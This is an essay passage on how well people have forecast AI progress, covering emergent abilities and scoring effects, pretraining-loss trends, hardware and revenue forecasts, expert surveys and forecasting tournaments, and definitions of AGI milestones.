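In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which an ability seemed to appear without warning. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Scores stay no better than random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. For example, GPT-3 models with a few billion parameters scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, while the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasoning in several steps and some specialised coding tasks among the examples.

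Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and the answer counts only if all ten are right.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
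| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, but a researcher who looked only at the last column would see a model that was useless for a long time and then suddenly good. When Schaeffer and his co-authors marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing marking rules.

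Any pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows this with a score that rises in proportion to the logarithm of a model's size. If the score gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in size, a series of models, each ten times the size of the one before, might score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. With a pass mark of 45, the first three fail and the last two pass.

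This deals well with the claim that abilities arrive suddenly, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them. To forecast with the table, someone has to choose the task in advance, know roughly how many steps it takes, and measure the accuracy of each step in models that still fail the whole task. Schaeffer and his co-authors knew which tasks to examine because Wei and others had already found that large models could do them.

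Knowing the task isn't always enough for a good forecast either. If a job takes a hundred steps, a model that gets 98 percent of steps right will finish it without a mistake 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.5 percent, 61 percent of the time. A forecast of per-step accuracy that was off by half a percentage point would look excellent on a graph but could be badly wrong about how often the model would finish the job without a mistake.

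All-or-nothing marking reflects a difference that matters to users, because a program with one wrong line may not run, even if the other 99 lines are correct. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that the coding models of November 2025 had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois attributed the same impression to falling error rates at each step. So a model's ability can improve gradually while its users notice a rather abrupt change.

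### Gradual, but still unforeseen

Some researchers think that the choice of score does not explain all of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to modular arithmetic and translation between French and English as tasks where changing the score does not make performance predictable. It also disputes the statistic that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to identify jumps, which divides the total rise in the score by the median step between models. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below their threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

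*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain these changes, so something inside the models probably did reorganise. The changes don't show whether the models could do anything new as a result.

The most informative experiment is in Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than thirty models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss, meaning that they predicted text equally well, got the same scores whatever their size. A small model trained on a lot of text could therefore match a large one trained on less. Within one family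 of models, loss seems to be an excellent summary of how far training has progressed.

On eight of the task sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and two sets of school mathematics problems. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. The shared threshold is striking, but the four sets aren't independent cases, because one of the mathematics sets is a translation of the other.

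Du and colleagues then tried to make the threshold disappear by using finer scores on the exam questions. They looked at the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can register an improvement too small to change its answer. This probability also stayed at chance level above the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without knowing any more about the subject. With four options, a model that puts 100 percent on an option chosen at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75.

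After the threshold, scores climbed gradually. The ability did not appear suddenly, yet nobody could have predicted it by extending the earlier scores. People in the dispute often treat suddenness and unpredictability as the same thing. Du and colleagues trained 28 of the smaller models on no more than 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the four hard sets. Someone who had only these models would have forecast that scores on the English exam would stay at 25 percent, even though the loss and the trivia scores were improving as expected.

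*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a different explanation, that these abilities combine things the models already had: memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. That would make the new abilities less mysterious, but a forecaster would still need to know which combinations would work and how strong each component would have to be.

### Forecasting a particular score

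Forecasts can be good when a developer chooses the task in advance. The best-known early example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI accurately predicted the finished model's loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, excluding the hardest, from models trained with up to a thousand times less computing.

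The same report describes a task in which the model reads about someone who takes a bet and has to judge whether the decision was sensible, given the odds. A man who risks 100 dollars for a small chance of winning 5 has made a bad decision even if he wins. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, apparently because they gave more weight to the outcome. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong forecast, however precisely someone had measured it.

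Later researchers usually forecast in two stages. They use the size of the model and its training data to predict the loss on the correct answers to a particular task, and then use that loss to predict accuracy. In December 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried this with a set of small models that together took about 1 percent as much computing power to train as the two models they wanted to predict. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the real scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points.

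A broader check in 2025 by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues was less encouraging. They reanalysed earlier results and found that task scores followed a predictable scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. In the rest, scores were noisy, rose late, or even fell. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. So loss follows a scaling law much more reliably than the task scores people want it to predict.

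Predicting an average over many tasks is easier. In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each model's loss after pretraining and fitted a linear formula that predicts its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from that loss and its release date. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the scores. However, it was fitted to models that had already come out, which is easier than predicting the next one, and the index gives a model's overall level without showing which abilities it has.

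The formula needs the release date because newer models scored higher than older models with the same loss. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent) came from something that loss doesn't measure.

Most of it probably came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how this stage can make a forecast wrong. Epoch repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve, including one with a vertical asymptote, to the earlier results on each of four measures of ability, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair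 of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has taught to work through a problem before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

Nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed. The two-line fit works because it relies on knowing that developers had changed their method, which nobody could have learned by extending the first line. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, didn't speed up. Epoch also warns that the three measures that did speed up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

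### The year that loss left its trend

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. He treats prediction and compression as the same thing, since a good guess about what comes next saves having to store it. He also proposes that AI companies compare their losses and use them to set shared safety standards.

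The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own software that the models had not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The table's middle column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives the right token.

| Loss | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
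| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | the first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | "further transformative capabilities", expected |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

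The size of the change in pace is less certain than the change itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figure for the ratio of the new pace to the old is between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The old pace was so close to zero that small changes to it greatly alter the ratio. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, as much as the first trend line falls in over three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it then hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

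Some of the shape may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for it. If a passage has a total loss of 30, the loss per token is 1.0 when the passage is divided into 30 tokens and 1.2 when it is divided into 25 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress in the middle years. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen code to test on. Ord suggests that the whole shape might be an artifact, and points out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would help them on this test in particular. Ivanov's results slightly reduce that last concern, because losses on code, web pages and other text were closely correlated in the downloadable models.

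If the acceleration is real, it is a problem for anyone who chose loss because it was predictable. Under the scaling law, each hundredfold increase in computing reduces loss by less than the one before, so the curve should flatten if computing grows steadily, but OpenAI's became steeper. Either the inputs grew much faster than before, or OpenAI found better methods or better data, in which case the old formula no longer describes its models. OpenAI's chart plots the losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against computing, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

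### What came with the faster fall

According to Techkoll, METR found no turn in either the ECI or its own capability index to match the sharp turn in loss, although one would expect such a turn to show up in what the models can do. Epoch AI's figures for the months around the turn are consistent with this finding. The best OpenAI model scored 150 in August 2025, about 155 in December and 158.5 in early March 2026, a steady pace of about 15 points a year. However, March is too soon after the turn to settle the matter.

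The opposite happened in 2024 and 2025, when abilities improved quickly while the loss barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart the same way and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

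The ten-step problem shows how two models with the same loss can differ so much. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves 35 percent of the problems. Suppose reinforcement learning then teaches it to check its work, and it fixes nine out of ten mistakes. Its effective accuracy is now 99 percent per step, and it solves 90 percent of the problems. It predicts the next token no better than before, so its loss hasn't changed. METR researchers have proposed a similar explanation for the missing turn, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note. Models differ in how well they use additional output, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss stays the same.

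A model could even be very capable with an infinite loss. Ivanov imagines one that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, and so never writes it. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the text, but it might be brilliant at everything else. This extreme case shows that the link between loss and ability depends on how developers happen to train their models.

Anthropic's experience is similar to OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But according to Techkoll, he found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability scores while barely changing the loss. Anthropic's loss, like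 OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their loss levels are not comparable.

The timing of such breaks can also mislead people about their cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) split the capability index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since that year. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to AI that helps to build AI, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Either cause would produce the same bend in the curve, but they imply very different things about what happens next.

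Mathematics is the strongest candidate for an ability that came with lower loss, since OpenAI says its mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. But that model had presumably also gone through reinforcement learning, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The association was also drawn in hindsight. Yudkowsky complained, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart. Outsiders could hardly have done so, because OpenAI had not published the chart. But OpenAI had the figures, and it doesn't seem to have announced beforehand that new mathematics would come at 0.76.

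Pachocki has made a forecast of this kind, that further transformative capabilities will come at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace since February, a model would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, and at the earlier pace it would take nearly three years. Even if the date were known, "transformative" doesn't specify a task, so almost any impressive result could count as fulfilling the forecast. He is more specific about pretraining, where he thinks AI could conceivably produce a great many advances in a short time, as it has in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Those advances would change how fast the loss falls.

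## How forecasts of amounts and of abilities have fared

It is too early to judge Pachocki's forecast, but many older forecasts can now be checked. If growth in amount is easier to foresee than a new ability, forecasts of computing power, prices or revenue should have been more accurate than forecasts of what machines would be able to do. The record supports this less clearly than one might expect.

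The two sorts of error are easier to compare when both are expressed as lengths of time. If a company's revenue doubles every five months and turns out to be twice what someone predicted, the forecast was only five months out.

### Computing power

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about 6,000 dollars in today's money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over 10,000 dollars and performed about 11 trillion, which was some 1,800 times too slow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubles about every two and a half years. At that pace, closing the gap would take about 27 years.

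In Kurzweil's defense, *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* argues that the trend on his best-known chart held from 1900 through 2023, and adds a recent graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, as the latest point. That card cost about 270 dollars and performs roughly 21 trillion calculations a second. Four years after the deadline, even 6,000 dollars' worth of these cards would be about forty times too slow to meet the forecast. A trend can look unbroken on a logarithmic chart of a whole century even when a forecast for one year is badly wrong.

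Moravec did much better. In the 1980s, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he predicted that a 10,000-dollar computer would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. The iMac Pro that counts against Kurzweil's forecast almost exactly fulfils this one. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives his reasoning: computer vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to do what the retina does, and the brain is 100,000 times larger, so he estimated its power at 100 million MIPS. Grace (2015) found that hardware prices were within a factor of about three of his graph. Five of the AMD cards would now roughly match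 his figure for the brain, at a cost of about 1,350 dollars.

Kurzweil and Moravec gave nearly the same date for brain-level hardware, but Kurzweil's estimate of the computing a brain needs was 200 times Moravec's. At Epoch AI's pace of hardware progress, a 200-fold improvement takes almost 19 years. So the date depended as much on a guess about the brain as on the price of chips, and nobody has settled how much computing a mind requires.

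Forecasts of training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model, have also had mixed results. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. Extending that trend from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017, would have put the largest run of March 2023 at over half a million times AlphaGo Zero's compute. GPT-4, which came out that month, used roughly a hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero, by outside estimates. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, xAI's Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, would have used 25 to 43 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch estimates that it used about 24 times as much.

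Even a good trend needs regular correction. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2.5 years in its older data. This difference has little effect on a two-year forecast, but it compounds and becomes very large over twenty years.

### Vinge's window

The best-known date for the singularity rests on the same hardware trend. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "in thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge (2010) kept the same window in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk that year.

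The lower end of Vinge's range has held up, and the upper end is still four years away. The forecast is hard to grade because "surprised" could mean that he gave the years outside that range a 5 percent chance or a 30 percent chance. It is also unclear whether a machine that surpasses people in mathematics but miscounts mugs would be the greater intelligence he had in mind.

Vinge knew that the step from hardware to minds was the weak one in his forecast. He describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought that the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while others thought they might be ten orders short. Those estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or about 57 years of progress at Epoch AI's pace. He also expected many false starts in developing the software. So someone could have forecast the hardware perfectly and still had little idea when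 to expect an intelligent machine.

In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked*, Kurzweil dated the two steps separately, expecting brain-level hardware for 1,000 dollars by 2020 and the software around 2030. He later settled on 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expected growth in computing power to produce human-level AI, and his hardware forecast for 2019 was badly wrong. Even so, the 2029 date now looks far more plausible than it did to most AI researchers when he chose it, and it may be nearly right.

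### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid relying on one confident person, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for an even chance of such machines was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents chose years in the distant future.

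*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports three surveys that used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But between the last two surveys, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only a year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

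Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The date for an even chance was 2116, about 70 years later than for every task. This gap makes little sense, since an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it, but these respondents had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away.

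A simpler change of wording also shifted the forecasts. Some respondents were asked for the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task, and their typical answer was 17 years away. Others were asked how probable this was by certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Because rewording the question doubled the forecast, the answers are weak evidence of when this will happen.

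But vague wording can't explain the surveys' largest known error. In 2023, researchers expected machines to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey of over a thousand researchers, the median date was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation of that result could take several years, but the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

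Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, though he was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would find a solution, or substantially help to find one, by 2040. The panel was right that a solution was likely, though it presumably expected one to take longer. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

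### A gold medal at 2.3 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025.

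One question was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three written tests. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

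These four forecasts were poor, but their errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve would probably get all four wrong. The tournament also includes large errors about amounts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 4.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected 3.50, but it cost 7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000. These forecasts were about 32 and 60 times the actual figure of about 10,000 tonnes.

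Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Such a program does well when a quantity changes slowly and has a long record, as many did in the tournament. It would have been little help with the Olympiad, because no medal had yet been won and there was little trend to extend.

### Abilities that people forecast well

People can forecast an ability quite well when it has a score and they are looking only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

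| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
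| Annual rate of revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast had the largest proportional error, although revenue is the item in the table that is most clearly an amount. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was actually about 6.4 billion dollars at the end of 2024, and it then grew 4.8-fold in a year. At that rate, the forecast was only about five months behind.

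Even good forecasts of test scores quickly go out of date. In August 2025, Todd expected the best model to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to Todd, the score had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

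He chose the right measure but extrapolated it wrongly, which he blames on two mistakes. He thought progress might slow to its rate before 2024, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that a rise from 2 to 4 percent would be followed by a similar rise from 10 to 12, when steady growth on a logarithmic scale would go from 10 to 20.

Some forecasts of abilities that no score measures have also done well. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten that Cotra made in January. For each of five subjects, she gave an easier task about an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one about 20 percent. If she was well calibrated, about four easy tasks and one hard one should happen. By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and it could probably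 make a simple two-hour game. It had not clearly made a coherent four-minute film or organised a child's birthday party. Of the hard tasks, only the one in mathematics looked anywhere near done. Cotra judged that progress was 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but that her sense of which tasks were harder was very good.

### From under 1 percent to 100

Forecasters had almost no trend to extend for ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzle tests that Chollet started. The test consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

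In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It did so on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, which is the same for every company, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, offered a rough precedent. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8 percent a year and a half later. Someone who expected the new test to last as long would have predicted a near-perfect score in the autumn of 2027. That score came about ten months earlier on the adapted set-up, but the forecast is still reasonable for the standard one.

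So even the precise question "Will a model score 100 percent this year?" had two correct answers, depending on what software a company could put around its model. People who want to know whether machines can learn unfamiliar games can't tell from the score how much of the missing 30 points the engineers supplied.

### Deciding when a milestone has arrived

It is harder to judge whether larger milestones have been reached, and every method of judging leaves something out. For its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. The question has a clear answer, but forecasters had to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as progress in AI.

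*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the institute's continuing panel agree that it has, rather than leaving the decision to one judge. The system must be on sale and, for at most five times the cost of human labour, outperform a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The experts also expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

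The definition excludes physical work and the last tenth of the tasks, which may need the most judgment. It also counts a low-cost, tireless imitation of good workers as AGI, even if it has no ability that workers lack.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. This definition avoids having to say what research ability is, but no company will ever face the choice, so people will have to infer what it would choose. An earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, is defined the same way for software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear which METR time horizon would correspond to this milestone, or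 whether any finite horizon would.

The AI Futures Project has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and his colleagues expected it later. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

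The main reason was an amount that Lifland and colleagues had failed to predict. They infer that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7 from METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4 percent. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Those dates agree fairly well, but they depend on the same few months of unusual growth, which METR could measure only roughly.

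Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped devise the universal measure of intelligence, defines "Minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the kinds of mental task people can typically do. He has proposed giving a candidate a wide range of tests and then letting a team of people spend months looking for an ordinary mental task that it fails. In November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 above 50 percent, provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His forecast has changed unusually little since the end of 2011, when he wrote that 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AGI and that his average date was 2028.

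His test suits machines with uneven abilities, since one glaring weakness is enough to fail. But the result depends on how hard the team looks for weaknesses, and the test deliberately covers only what ordinary people can do. Unlike Hassabis's test of rediscovering general relativity, it doesn't require a new idea, so a machine could pass it without showing the kind of change that Vinge expected.

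### Why the forecasts missed

Measured in years, the largest errors about amounts and abilities are about the same size.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened | The forecast date was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's brain-level computer | 2019 | about 1,800 times too slow | about 27 years too early |
| Moravec's brain-level computer | 2020s | within reach by 2023 | right |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion in 2025 | $30.4 billion | about 5 months too late |
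| Todd's 97 percent on FrontierMath | 2030 | 94 percent in 2026 | over 3 years too late |
| A famous mathematical problem, by the 2024 survey | about 2054 | 2026 | about 28 years too late |

Famous failed predictions make abilities look harder to forecast than they are. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and he is still quoted for it. His colleagues were more careful. In a poll of 67 computer scientists from the early 1970s, cited by Müller and Bostrom, only 1 percent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence in ten years, and 17 percent in twenty. At a conference in 2006, 41 percent of voters said that machines would *never* simulate every aspect of human intelligence, a forecast that is rarely quoted but may turn out worse than Simon's.

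The recent record also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had settled five, and four had failed because they expected too much too soon. One of the four was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked at surveys over much the same period and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Loud predictions are mostly bold ones, so their failures are a poor guide to what most forecasters believed.

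*AI 2027* is a useful check because it contains predictions of both amounts and abilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that the quantities moved at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. If amounts were easier to forecast, one would expect the reverse. But they graded their own work, and it is easier to count a description in words as fulfilled than a number. Cotra met the same problem with her prediction that AI might write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. The AI systems had the theorems but perhaps could not explain them well enough, and she decided that her prediction had come true "in spirit".

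Missing precedents seem to explain more of the forecasting errors than the difference between amounts and abilities does. Records of the price of computing go back a century, and forecasters can predict it well if they get the pace right. For FrontierMath, a crowd had a run of recent scores to work from and predicted the next year's almost exactly. Carbon removal is an amount, but it had barely begun, so forecasters had to imagine an industry that did not yet exist. A trend can also stop being a precedent when its pace changes, as happened with AI revenue in 2025 and OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

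Even with precedents, forecasters can't tell how much of a resource, such as computing power, a new ability will need. Moravec correctly forecast the price of 100 million MIPS, but that didn't mean a machine with that much computing power would think like a person. This problem is specific to forecasting abilities, and more data on prices doesn't solve it.

In the 2022 tournament, a good record on short-term questions did little to show whom to trust about the long term. Participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100, and the most accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future about as much as everyone else. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, did find that futurists with poor records tended to apply a few big ideas to everything and rarely examined their past mistakes.

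## Whether a greater mind is unpredictable in principle

The researchers who expected a famous mathematical problem to remain unsolved until about 2054 could have forecast correctly if they had known more. Vinge made the stronger claim that no amount of learning beforehand would let people foresee what superhuman minds will do.

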